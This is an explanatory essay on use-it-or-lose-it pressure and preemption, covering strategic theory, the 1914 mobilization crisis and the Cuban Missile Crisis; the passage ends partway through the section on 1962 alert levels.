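# Use-it-or-lose-it pressure in 1914, the Cuban Missile Crisis, Able Archer 83 and the Petrov false alarm

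## What is use-it-or-lose-it pressure, and how can we tell whether it drove a decision?

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to use military forces early in a crisis because an enemy's first move might destroy them or make them useless. The phrase comes from the nuclear age, when planners worried that an enemy could hit their bombers and missiles on the ground. Strategists also apply the idea to earlier armies. A general who calls up reservists two days after the enemy does may lose a province, or the chance to attack at all. This pressure could lead two governments into a war neither wanted, because each moved in the expectation that the other would.

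The argument that use-it-or-lose-it pressure is dangerous rests mostly on four episodes. In July 1914 the European powers mobilized within days of one another, calling up reservists and moving their armies to war positions, and a general war followed. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at an early-warning center, judged that a computer report of American missile launches was false. That November some Soviet forces raised their readiness during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Only the 1914 crisis ended in war. People often cite these episodes as proof of the danger without saying what the pressure is supposed to have made anyone do. In *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera complained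 that American strategists had long assumed that the First World War was preemptive but had not made clear whether or how.

### Pressure, preemption and their neighbors

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is an incentive that leaders can feel and still resist. Preemption, which may follow, means attacking or mobilizing because leaders believe the other side is about to do so. *Preemptive and Preventive War* (Barnes and Stoll, 2007) gives a hypothetical Cold War example in which the United States decodes a Soviet order for a nuclear first strike and strikes before the Soviet weapons leave the ground.

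A state launches a preventive attack, by contrast, because it expects the balance of power to worsen later, though no enemy attack is imminent. In Barnes and Stoll's example, American leaders conclude that the Soviet Union will attack some day and that in a few years it will be able to do far more damage. They therefore strike while the odds are better.

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. Like preemption, this policy is attractive because commanders fear losing their missiles, but a commander who launches on warning believes the enemy has already attacked. A crew can also start a war by launching an attack by mistake, without believing that the enemy has attacked or fearing that it will strike first.

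Moving first can mean mobilizing rather than attacking. Van Evera counts four kinds of preemption, because the move a government fears can be an attack or a mobilization, and so can its response. A government might mobilize only to avoid being the last to do so, without wanting to fight, and still set off the events that lead to war. Van Evera's example is Russia in 1914.

### What makes moving first worth it

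First-move advantage is the difference between how a war goes for a state if it moves first and how it goes if the enemy does. Van Evera argues that its size depends on how far a state can mobilize or prepare an attack before the enemy notices and responds, how much a secret move would shift the ratio of forces between the two sides, and how much valuable territory that shift would allow the state to conquer or save.

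The incentive disappears if any of the three is missing. An army that can double its strength at the frontier in a week gains nothing if the enemy sees the trains on the first day and starts its own. A secret head start doesn't help either if the enemy's forts can hold against the larger force. In a nuclear crisis the prize is seldom land, so the third item becomes how many of the enemy's weapons a first strike would destroy and how much damage the surviving weapons could still do.

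Leaders act on what they believe about armies and railways, whether or not it is true. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera argues that moving first seldom brings much reward and that states often exaggerate the reward. If he is right, leaders may have felt the pressure even when a historian can prove that a first strike would have failed.

### How much fear does it take?

We can model how first-move advantage and fear combine. Suppose a state loses 0 in peace, A in a war if it moves first, and B in a war if the enemy moves first, with B larger than A. Let p be the chance that the enemy will attack.

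Moving first brings war for certain, at a cost of A. Waiting brings war only with probability p, so its expected cost is p × B. Moving first pays only if p × B is greater than A, or

p > A/B.

If, for illustration, a state would suffer A = 40 units of damage by moving first and B = 100 if the enemy did, it should move first when it thinks an enemy attack is more than 40 percent likely. If A is 95 instead, moving first still has an advantage, but the state has to be more than 95 percent sure of being attacked before that advantage is worth starting a war. Adding the same large loss to both outcomes has a similar effect. With 900 more units of damage whoever moves first, the original 40 and 100 become 940 and 1,000, and the threshold rises from 40 to 94 percent. On this arithmetic, weapons that make any war ruinous weaken the temptation to strike first, unless striking first would avert most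 of the ruin.

If war is certain (p = 1), a government loses B by waiting and A by moving first, so it does better to move first whenever B is even slightly larger than A. A government that would never start a war to save 5 units out of 100 will move early to save them once it is convinced that war is coming anyway. A belief that war is inevitable can therefore influence the decision more than the advantage of striking first, and the two are easy to confuse afterward.

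Setting the loss from peace at zero is generous, because peace could mean a humiliating retreat. If that retreat is a loss of 20, a state that waits loses 20 if no attack comes and 100 if one does. With A still at 40, the threshold falls from 40 percent to 25 percent. A government unhappy with the peace on offer therefore needs less fear of attack to act, and part of its reason for acting is something other than fear.

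### Reciprocal fear

The model takes p as given. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a defense think tank, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether p could be self-reinforcing. He reworked the problem in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). The chapter opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and so on. It seems that a small temptation to shoot on each side could grow with each round of this reasoning until somebody fires.

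Schelling found that fear of attack does not build on itself between two calculating players. In his game each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it surprises the other, −0.5 if the other surprises it, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident. If that probability is 20 percent for both, holding back is still the best choice for both, and each knows that the other can see this, so the risk stays at 20 percent apiece. If either side's probability passes 50 percent, the other has reason to strike first, the riskier side knows it, and both attack. Either both sides choose to attack or neither does, and there is no "multiplier" by which layers of "he thinks I think" gradually raise the original risks.

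Fear does compound in two other situations. In one, the people with the guns act from nervousness. Each sees the other's hand shake, becomes more likely to shoot, and frightens the other further. In Schelling's other case, which matters more for the nuclear crises, both sides act calmly but rely on warning systems that can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. A government that grows more worried about a surprise attack will sensibly order its watch officers to demand less proof before they respond. That makes a missed attack less likely and a false alarm more likely. The enemy now faces a greater risk of an accidental attack, so it lowers its own standard of proof. Each adjustment is reasonable on its own, but together they put both sides in more danger.

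A state may therefore gain by limiting its own ability to achieve surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Either step can help produce crisis stability, in which neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted.

In *Causes of War*, Van Evera concludes that first-move advantages rarely produce a reciprocal fear of surprise attack like that of the householder and the burglar, though he calls this the main danger people ascribe to such advantages. More often, he argues, one state strikes to keep an opponent from striking first. States also hide their strength and their grievances to avoid provoking such a strike, which makes diplomacy harder and miscalculation more likely.

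### How often do states go to war for this reason?

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 interstate wars fought between 1816 and 1980 and classed a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Three qualified: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbors in 1967. He found that other motives also contributed to all three.

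Reiter's explanation for the rarity is largely political. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor, and may lose allies, neutral opinion and domestic support that are worth more than the military advantage. In October 1973, Israel's government expected an Egyptian and Syrian attack within hours but decided against an air strike, partly to keep American support. In the model, such losses raise A, the cost of a war that one starts oneself. Bargaining theory also helps explain the rarity. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, the advantage of striking first has to outweigh the costs of war before it rules out every settlement that both sides would accept, and it is rarely that large.

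The counts that seem to contradict Reiter's mostly measure something else. *Causes of War* lists about seven major wars since 1740 that plausibly stemmed from real or perceived first-move advantages. The list includes all three of Reiter's wars, but Van Evera also counts wars that arose from the secrecy and false optimism that such advantages encourage.

Dan Lindley's *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) gives a much higher figure. Its best estimate is that 29 percent of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 were preemptive or preventive. Lindley used existing databases to judge whether each attacker was a "revisionist", meaning a state that wanted to overturn the existing order, rather than reading the record of each war for motives. He counted the 15 wars in which a state content with the status quo attacked a revisionist, reasoning that it must have acted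 out of fear. He excluded the 53 in which a revisionist attacked a contented state. The remaining 11 were unclear, but their attackers tended to be relatively weak, like those in the 15, so he estimated that about eight of them also counted, which brings the total to 23.

That last step is loose because it rests on average power scores, not on evidence about the 11 wars themselves, and Lindley calls the numbers suggestive. A larger problem is that his method cannot separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. The databases hold no information on how imminent a threat was, so the method cannot distinguish a state that feared an attack next week from one that feared decline over ten years. It also produces some strange results, such as putting the Vietnam War in the preemptive-or-preventive group, which Lindley admits many analysts would resist. The First World War is left out of that group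 because the databases list Austria-Hungary as both the attacker and the revisionist. Lindley's higher count therefore omits the best-known candidate for a preemptive war, while Reiter's lower count includes it. Reiter's three in 67 is the better guide to how often preemption occurs, though it depends on his judgment of which motive came first in each war.

Neither count can show how dangerous the pressure is, because both start from wars and leave out crises that ended in peace. One of the databases that Lindley used records about 2,300 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force against another, compared with 79 major wars. A count of three preemptive wars could mean that leaders felt strong pressure to move first in only three crises and went to war each time, or that they felt it in 300 and resisted it in all but three. Cuba and the two alarms of 1983 are among the crises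 that the counts leave out, which is a good reason to study them. But they are famous because they were frightening, so they cannot represent the typical crisis.

A count of preemptive wars can miss some of the effect even where war did come. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, have even chances of winning a war over it, and would each lose 10 by fighting. Each can expect 40 from war, so both would accept any division that gives each at least 40. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning to 55 percent, each will demand at least 45, and the range of divisions both would accept shrinks by half. Negotiations may then fail over something unrelated, such as a bluff or a misjudgment, and a historian would have no reason to call the war preemptive.

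### Four questions for each case

Totals of this kind cannot establish what happened in a particular crisis. That requires evidence of what particular people believed and ordered, which is often thin. Van Evera warns that the motives of 1914 "cannot be determined with finality" and that historians have to infer them from circumstances and earlier beliefs. Four questions make the inference easier to check.

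1. Did decision-makers see a first-move advantage? What counts is what they thought they would gain by moving first, or lose by moving second, whether or not they were right.

2. Did they think an attack was coming? General hostility is not enough. They had to expect a move soon, and with something like the confidence that the threshold requires.

3. Did they act earlier because of it? This is the hardest to establish. Useful evidence includes an order that followed a report of enemy preparations, an argument in council about lost days, or a plan that someone brought forward. An alert, which raises readiness but stops short of an order to attack, may be a sign of the pressure or only a precaution.

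4. What else explains the act? A government may have wanted the war anyway, feared decline over the longer run, meant to frighten the other side into concessions, or simply made a mistake.

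## Did the race to mobilize cause war in 1914?

The crisis of July 1914, the only one of the four to end in war, grew out of a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with German backing, sent it an ultimatum on 23 July. Russia supported Serbia. France was Russia's ally, and Britain had looser ties to both. Contemporaries called these three powers the Entente.

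Russia mobilized in three steps. It first took preliminary measures that would let it mobilize faster later. It then called up troops against Austria-Hungary only (partial mobilization), and finally extended the call-up to the German frontier (general mobilization). The clock times for the Russian orders and the German response come from Van Evera.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | At 4 p.m. Russia starts telegraphing orders for preliminary measures; the last goes out at 3:26 the next morning. France begins preliminary measures of its own. |
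| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilization. Austria-Hungary bombards Belgrade. |
| 30 July | At 6 p.m. Russia orders general mobilization. |
| 31 July | Berlin gets reliable confirmation at 11:45 a.m. and orders preliminary mobilization at 1 p.m. Germany sends ultimatums to Russia and France. |
| 1 August | Germany orders full mobilization, declares war on Russia and invades Luxembourg. |
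| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany. |
| 5 August | German troops attack the forts at Liège. |

### Why German mobilization meant war

Mobilizing meant calling up reservists and taking them to the frontier by train. An army could then wait there, but the German army could not, because its General Staff had no plan for mobilizing without attacking. German planners expected to fight France and Russia together and to be outnumbered once Russia had brought up troops from across its empire. They planned to defeat France in the weeks before then by marching through Belgium, and then turn east. Historians call this the Schlieffen Plan, after the general who devised it.

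The route ran through Liège, a Belgian fortress city with a vital railway junction. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, thought his troops could seize it only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts. Units of the standing army would therefore attack as soon as Berlin ordered mobilization, long before the reservists were in position. The General Staff kept this so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know of it, and the Kaiser may not have known either. British leaders did not know that a German mobilization order was also an order to attack. They spent part of the crisis on peace proposals that assumed talks could continue after the armies had mobilized.

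### The evidence for preemption

Van Evera argues that whether the war was preemptive depends on the motives behind five acts: Russia's three mobilization orders, the French preliminary measures of 25 to 30 July, and the German attack on Liège. If Russia and France called up their armies to get ahead of Germany, preemption set off the German mobilization that led to war. If Germany hurried to attack Liège to forestall the Belgians, preemption helps explain why Germany could not mobilize without going to war.

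Leaders talked as if days mattered. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told the cabinet on 29 July that each day's delay in calling up reservists would cost France ten to twelve miles of territory. Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize on 30 July, warning that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". A Russian minister told Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, that delay would lead to "certain catastrophe". Most of them were trying to get an order signed and had reason to exaggerate. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, however, thought Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and still finish first, though at other moments he too wanted to move early.

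Russian and French leaders also believed that Germany could prepare unobserved. Sazonov wrote later that the Germans could call up many reservists quietly, by personal notice. Russian officers remembered the Balkan crisis of 1912, when Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia, on Russia's border, without Russian intelligence noticing. Sazonov apparently thought that Russia could hide its general mobilization too. He lost that hope the next morning, when the German ambassador came to the foreign ministry with one of the red posters announcing the call-up.

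Governments tried to conceal four of the five acts. The Russian government announced the other, its partial mobilization, partly because it wanted Vienna to take the warning seriously.

Van Evera estimates that adversaries usually noticed signs of secret measures within about 6 to 18 hours and took another day or two to respond. He estimates that a state could gain at most roughly 2 to 4 days by going first. This is longer than the delay itself, seemingly because the state would start a day or two ahead of its enemy rather than a day or two behind. Leaders described delays of about that length as fateful, which makes it more plausible that the fear of falling behind influenced them. In practice, Russia gained less from its general mobilization, since Germany responded with preliminary measures 19 hours after the order.

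Van Evera concludes that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure", but one of his own findings limits that claim further. He thinks Germany decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one. If so, Russia's general mobilization, the order that looks most like preemption, was enough to bring on the war but not necessary for it.

### Did the generals take over?

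Popular accounts went much further. In *The Guns of August* (1962), which President Kennedy read before the Cuban crisis, Barbara Tuchman wrote that heads of state tried to back away but that "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". The historian Marc Trachtenberg attacked this view in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), arguing that statesmen understood that general mobilization would bring war and that the generals had not taken the decision from them. He returned to the subject in a scholarly forum, *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017).

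Russia's secrecy is good evidence that its leaders understood the danger of their preliminary measures. Trachtenberg points out that they could have taken these measures openly if they had thought them harmless. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead. On 29 July Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. Van Evera thinks instead that Russian leaders mobilized without fully realizing that Germany would have to attack, because German diplomats never told them so plainly. The difference between the two accounts is smaller than it seems, since Sazonov could know that he was running a grave risk of war without knowing that German troops would march as soon as Berlin ordered mobilization.

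Russian generals narrowed their government's choices. They had no plan for the partial mobilization Sazonov wanted, and told him that improvising one would make general mobilization impossible for some time. So their civilian superiors believed they had to choose between general mobilization and retreat. Van Evera suspects the generals exaggerated the difficulty because they thought it reckless to leave the German front uncovered.

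Germany's civilian and military leaders sent Austria-Hungary conflicting messages. At 3 a.m. on 30 July, Bethmann demanded that it accept a negotiated solution. The same day, Moltke was encouraging it to mobilize. But the German army did not get its own mobilization order that day, and the Prussian war ministry was reportedly indignant at the lost time. This suggests that the generals had not taken over the government.

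Historians disagree about what Bethmann was doing. In Trachtenberg's account, he had assumed that Russia was bluffing and gave up the gamble on 29 July, when he learned of the partial mobilization. Van Evera links the German change of course to a warning that day from Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, that Britain would probably join a continental war. Fritz Fischer, the German historian whose books of the 1960s put most of the blame for the war on Germany, believed that Bethmann was simply waiting for Russia to mobilize first and look like the aggressor. None of these historians describes Bethmann as driven by the fear of moving second. If he had been, news of Russian mobilization should have made him hurry, but he asked for negotiations the following night.

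Moltke did hurry. Fischer took the generals' impatience for eagerness to start the war, but Trachtenberg, drawing on Ulrich Trumpener's research into German intelligence, argues that they were reacting mainly to reports of Russian preparations. The German plan relied on Russia being slow to get ready, so every day that Russia prepared and Germany did not left less time to beat France. In a memorandum of 28 July, Moltke warned of "disastrous consequences" if this went on. This was the closest the crisis came to literal use-it-or-lose-it pressure, though a week's wait would have endangered Germany's war plan rather than its army.

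Russia's general mobilization is harder to classify. Nikolai Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, recalled that "we knew that war was inevitable" with Germany as well as Austria-Hungary, and that a partial mobilization would have left the German front open. The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the 2017 forum, likewise holds that Russia and France mobilized because they expected war within days. The threshold model implies that a government certain of war should take even a small head start, so we can infer little from the Russian order about how large an advantage Russia's leaders saw in moving first. Yanushkevich's testimony is also somewhat suspect, because he had helped to set off the war and had good reason to remember it as unavoidable.

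### Better now than later

German leaders also had a longer-term reason to fight, because they expected Russia to grow stronger. Russia had adopted a program to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years and was building railways that would move its troops west faster. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that within a few years Russia "will crush us by the number of her soldiers". After the war Jagow recalled that Moltke had asked him in May 1914 to pursue a policy aimed at provoking a war soon. Bethmann made the best-known admission in February 1918, when he told a visitor that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", according to the visitor's note, quoted in *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969). The generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years' time.

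Van Evera gives these motives separate weight and calls the war partly preventive. He thinks that German leaders narrowly preferred peace to a world war against the whole Entente, but preferred war to peace if they faced only Russia and France, Austria-Hungary fought beside them, and the German public believed the cause was just. A government with those preferences can want war without fearing an attack. It needs a suitable occasion, and a quarrel over Serbia guaranteed that Austria-Hungary would take part.

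Fischer went further and traced a decision for war to a meeting in December 1912, at which Moltke called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". The navy was not ready, and the Kaiser reluctantly agreed to wait. Trachtenberg checked the documents and found that they supported less than Fischer had claimed. Fischer had cited a memorandum as proof that Bethmann then wanted to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war, but in it the chancellor called the army's and navy's proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and forbade any press campaign for them. This weakens the case for a decision for war in 1912 but doesn't affect the statements made in 1914.

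Germany may not have been alone in thinking this way. At the height of the crisis General Édouard de Castelnau, second in rank in the French army, wrote that France would never find a strategically better occasion for war. Jack Snyder, a political scientist, has called 1914 "everyone's favored year for war", a description that Snyder and Levy (2015) debated in *Everyone's Favorite Year for War*. Trachtenberg finds the same thinking in Raymond Poincaré, the French president, who feared on 6 August that Germany might accept American mediation and emerge as strong as before. But France was already at war by then, so his fear is weak evidence of why the war began. Stephen Schuker, a historian who took part in the same forum, answers that preventive thinking in France and Russia was mostly confined to soldiers, who had little power in either country.

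### Was there a cult of the offensive?

Van Evera traces both the fear of delay and the fear of decline to one mistake, the belief that attackers had the advantage. He argues that if Europeans had understood how much machine guns, barbed wire and railways helped defenders, a few lost days would have mattered little, and Germany could have let Russia's army grow.

Scott Sagan disputed this in *1914 Revisited* (1986), arguing that the powers adopted offensive plans because they had allies to protect. France could not count on surviving an attack by the full German army, so Russia had to attack early enough to draw German troops east. On this account, a better understanding of machine guns would not have removed the pressure to act quickly. Van Evera had already attributed the tight alliances to the cult of the offensive, since states that think conquest is easy see losing an ally as too dangerous.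 But even a fairly cautious French general could want a Russian offensive simply because Germany might concentrate its forces against France.

Keir Lieber's *The New History of World War I* (2007) challenged the idea of a cult more directly. Using newer research on German military records, Lieber argued that German leaders expected a long and bloody war, understood modern weapons, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. Others support him on the first two points. The German historian Stig Förster, whose work Trachtenberg discusses, found that men like Moltke knew what a war would be like but had not prepared for it systematically. According to The National Interest's *The Great War*, military professionals had studied the Russo-Japanese War and knew how much new weapons had strengthened the defense, even if they did not yet know how to overcome it. On the other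 side of the debate, Van Evera collected many confident predictions, such as the Kaiser's promise to departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, though a send-off speech is poor evidence of what the General Staff believed.

Soldiers could also recognize the strength of the defense and still insist on attacking. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a German general and popular military writer, called defense the stronger form of fighting but thought the attacker had the advantage in a war as a whole. Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) had offered an institutional explanation. French officers favored the offensive partly because it justified a professional army when politicians wanted to rely more on reservists. German planners needed a quick victory and persuaded themselves that one was possible. Moltke could therefore expect a long war and still dread losing days at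 its start. Lieber's evidence weakens the idea of a cult of the offensive more than the idea that generals feared delay.

### The decision and its timing

Europe had used the same railways and reserve systems for years. Governments had managed earlier Balkan crises without a general war, as noted in a question to the historians in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014). In 1912 Austria-Hungary carried out the kind of secret mobilization that Russian generals feared in 1914, but no general war followed. Russian policy changed between 1912 and 1914. In November 1912 Prime Minister Vladimir Kokovtsov resisted military measures that he thought might lead to war. He lost his post early in 1914, and by July, Trachtenberg writes, most Russian leaders were willing to accept a confrontation over Serbia almost regardless of their military position.

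Even in the last days before the war, governments delayed military steps for political advantage. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, the powers considered a sudden strike less important than appearing to defend themselves. Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometers behind the border so that no stray incident could make France look like the aggressor. That same week, Joffre was calculating how many miles France would lose for each day of delay. Bethmann held back the German mobilization order until Russia had given its own.

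Herwig concludes in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* that the decision-makers in all five powers knew their choices could widen the war. The political scientist Jack Levy thinks they had less freedom. Reflecting on his 1990–91 article, he wrote that alliances, leaders' interests and domestic problems had already made war likely by the time of the assassination, and that leaders' options narrowed as the crisis went on. Van Evera and Trachtenberg disagree about how much fear of delay narrowed those options. Van Evera argues that this fear helped cause the Russian and French mobilizations and so, to a modest degree, the war. Trachtenberg argues that governments had accepted the risk of war over Serbia for political reasons, and that military pressure mainly affected when they acted.

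Bethmann's appeal to Vienna went out at 3 a.m. on 30 July, and Russia ordered general mobilization fifteen hours later. A longer pause could have saved the peace only if some settlement would have satisfied Austria-Hungary and left Serbia independent. Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little attention any capital had given to the terms. If no such settlement existed, the race to mobilize probably decided little more than the week in which the war began. If one did exist, the diplomats needed a few more days to find it, and fear of delay was one of the main reasons they did not get them.

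## Did fear of losing the missiles push either side toward attack in Cuba?

In October 1962, as in July 1914, officials argued about what they would lose by waiting a few days. An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October. President John Kennedy heard about them two days later and debated in secret with his advisers for most of a week before announcing a naval blockade on the 22nd. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take the missiles home. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, privately, to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

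Three groups had some reason to act early. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missiles before anyone could fire them. Khrushchev's government had put weapons where American aircraft could destroy many of them in a morning. And Soviet officers in Cuba and at sea sometimes had to decide whether to shoot without hearing from Moscow.

### Washington's deadline

At the first meeting, on the morning of 16 October, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked his colleagues to agree that any air strike would come before the missiles became operational, according to the transcript published by the JFK Library. He doubted that bombers could destroy all the operational missiles before their crews launched any. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wasn't sure this was the critical point, because a Soviet government that fired the missiles would be choosing general nuclear war. McNamara replied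 that the group did not know how Moscow controlled the warheads.

On the evening of 16 October, the CIA's deputy director, Marshall Carter, thought the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks, according to Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. By the 19th, photo analysts had already pronounced two sites ready. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, whether time was running out. In the transcript in Naftali and Zelikow's *The Presidential Recordings* (2001), McNamara called it highly questionable that the two sites were ready. Curtis LeMay, the air force chief, had just told Kennedy that a blockade would lead straight to war. Even so, he said that his planes could attack on Sunday the 21st but that he would prefer Tuesday, when the strike would be better prepared.

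Fear of an imminent Soviet attack played little part in the case for bombing. Naftali and Zelikow report that the chiefs presumed the Soviet Union would not start a nuclear war. McNamara thought the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all, and Kennedy remarked that the Soviets could already blow the country up. Kennedy worried more that Khrushchev would wait until the missiles were ready, when attacking Cuba would be too dangerous, and then put pressure on West Berlin. His brother Robert, the attorney general, wondered whether they should "get it over with" if war was coming within a year anyway. This was largely the reasoning behind a preventive attack, except that the chance to act would last days instead of years.

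The generals also wanted surprise. LeMay warned that during a blockade the mobile missiles would disappear into the woods. Naftali and Zelikow point out that the missiles, with their equipment, were far too large to move into dense woods, but that American officials took a few more days to realize this. Part of the advantage of striking without warning was therefore imaginary, which fits Van Evera's argument that such advantages often are.

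Even with surprise, the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. "We'll never get it all," Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy on the first evening. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, who led the strike planning, presented a plan for about 350 sorties, or 500 if the planes also attacked Soviet-built fighters and bombers on the ground. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Taylor could offer to destroy at most 90 percent of the known missiles, which were probably no more than 60 percent of the total.

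The Americans had located about 30 missiles and assumed there were 48. A strike that went as well as Taylor hoped would have destroyed 27 and left 21. Many of those 21 would have had no launcher, since the Americans thought they had found 36 of about 40 launchers. But the CIA believed 8 to 12 missiles were already operational, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

Taylor still recommended attacking the next morning without warning, according to CIA director McCone's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* (1962). McNamara drew the opposite conclusion. He had said on the 16th that he would strongly urge against attacking a launcher if he knew it had a warhead and could fire it. His deadline was at first an argument about when to strike, but it became an argument against striking at all once some missiles seemed ready. In the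 threshold model, surviving missiles would make moving first more dangerous, while an unprovoked Soviet attack looked unlikely. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), a study of how Kennedy's advisers reasoned, also finds that the feasibility of nuclear retaliation was a crucial predictor of American choices.

Doubts about the strike were only part of the case for the blockade. Robert Kennedy objected on 21 October to "a Pearl Harbor type of attack", and the president feared that the allies would blame him if the Soviets took Berlin in response. Taylor complained to the other chiefs about a "Pearl Harbor complex" at the White House, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. Minutes from the JFK Library show that the president also recognized the danger of waiting, since he pointed out on 20 October that more missiles would become operational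 during a blockade.

Reading history may have made President Kennedy more patient. In Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969), the president says he does not want anyone to write a book like Tuchman's account of 1914 about his own decisions and call it *The Missiles of October*. The memoir flatters both brothers, and it gives little sense of how Robert Kennedy spoke on 16 October, when he was taped wondering aloud about finding a pretext for war, such as to "sink the Maine again or something". If the president did say this about Tuchman's book, then an account that Trachtenberg considers badly wrong helped to make him careful.

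### Moscow's exposed weapons

The Soviet Union had shipped 36 medium-range R-12 missiles with nuclear warheads to Cuba, along with six for training. The longer-range R-14 missiles never arrived, although their warheads did. Soviet forces also had 98 tactical nuclear warheads for use against an invasion. On 20 November, the Soviet defense minister, Malinovsky, ordered General Issa Pliyev, the commander in Cuba, to send these home. His *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV* (1962), titled with the two men's code names, lists 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets, and 6 bombs. The American public learned about these weapons only decades later, when Soviet veterans described them at conferences recounted in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*.

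Soviet troops kept the warheads apart from the missiles. On 16 October Carter named a guarded site at Bejucal as the best candidate for a nuclear store, though he thought the evidence inadequate. The journalist Michael Dobbs found that the R-12 warheads had been there, as he reported in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008).

According to strategic theory, a government with such exposed weapons will ready them to fire or let local commanders use them before they are lost. Soviet leaders considered the second option. On 8 September officers drafted an order that would have let Pliyev use tactical missiles against an American landing if he lost contact with Moscow and had no other defense left. Malinovsky declined to sign it, according to Mark Kramer's article on Warsaw Pact nuclear operations.

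The question came up again on the night of 22 October, as the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, waited for Kennedy's speech. Notes printed by the Cold War International History Project show that members discussed an instruction allowing Pliyev to use tactical nuclear weapons against a landing but requiring further orders for the strategic missiles. Malinovsky advised waiting until 1 a.m., because acting sooner might give the Americans grounds to use atomic weapons themselves. The order he sent at 11:30 p.m. was much more restrictive. Pliyev was to raise readiness and repel an invasion with all his forces except the missile division and "all Beloborodov's cargo", meaning the nuclear warheads.

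On the afternoon of 27 October, Malinovsky confirmed "categorically" that Pliyev could not use nuclear weapons from missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas or aircraft without orders from Moscow. Malinovsky also told him that day to stop work on the missile sites. These telegrams contradict the claim, repeated in The Moscow Times (2012), that Soviet forces had authority to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion. Of the known orders, the unsigned September draft comes closest to giving them that authority.

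One Soviet move did fit the theory. Dobbs reports that on the night of 26 October, when Soviet officers in Cuba expected an American attack soon, they drove R-12 warheads from Bejucal to a launch area in central Cuba. This shortened the time they would need to fire, though the decision to fire remained with Moscow.

Kennedy did much the same with his own exposed missiles. The Jupiters in Turkey and Italy stood above ground within easy reach of a Soviet strike. On 21 October he wanted to be sure that nobody would fire them without his authorization, even if Soviet forces attacked them. The Joint Chiefs opposed any further steps to ensure this. Kennedy would rather lose the Jupiters than let a local commander start a nuclear war with them.

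Fidel Castro made the clearest case for preemption. In a letter to Khrushchev of 26 October, he predicted an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He wrote that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and that would be the moment to eliminate the danger forever. Khrushchev replied on 30 October that Castro had proposed a first strike that would have started a thermonuclear world war, in which Cuba would have burned first. Castro objected that he had meant a response to an invasion already under way. He was still asking for a nuclear strike before any American one, but he did not control the weapons.

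### The alert and the nuclear balance

The United States had far more weapons that could reach the other side's homeland, and it put them on alert. The State Department's *Telegram 6830 from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Certain Military Commands* ordered American forces worldwide to readiness level DEFCON 3 when Kennedy announced the blockade. Two days later the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles, went to DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for war. The Soviet government announced it was canceling leave and raising the readiness of its troops.

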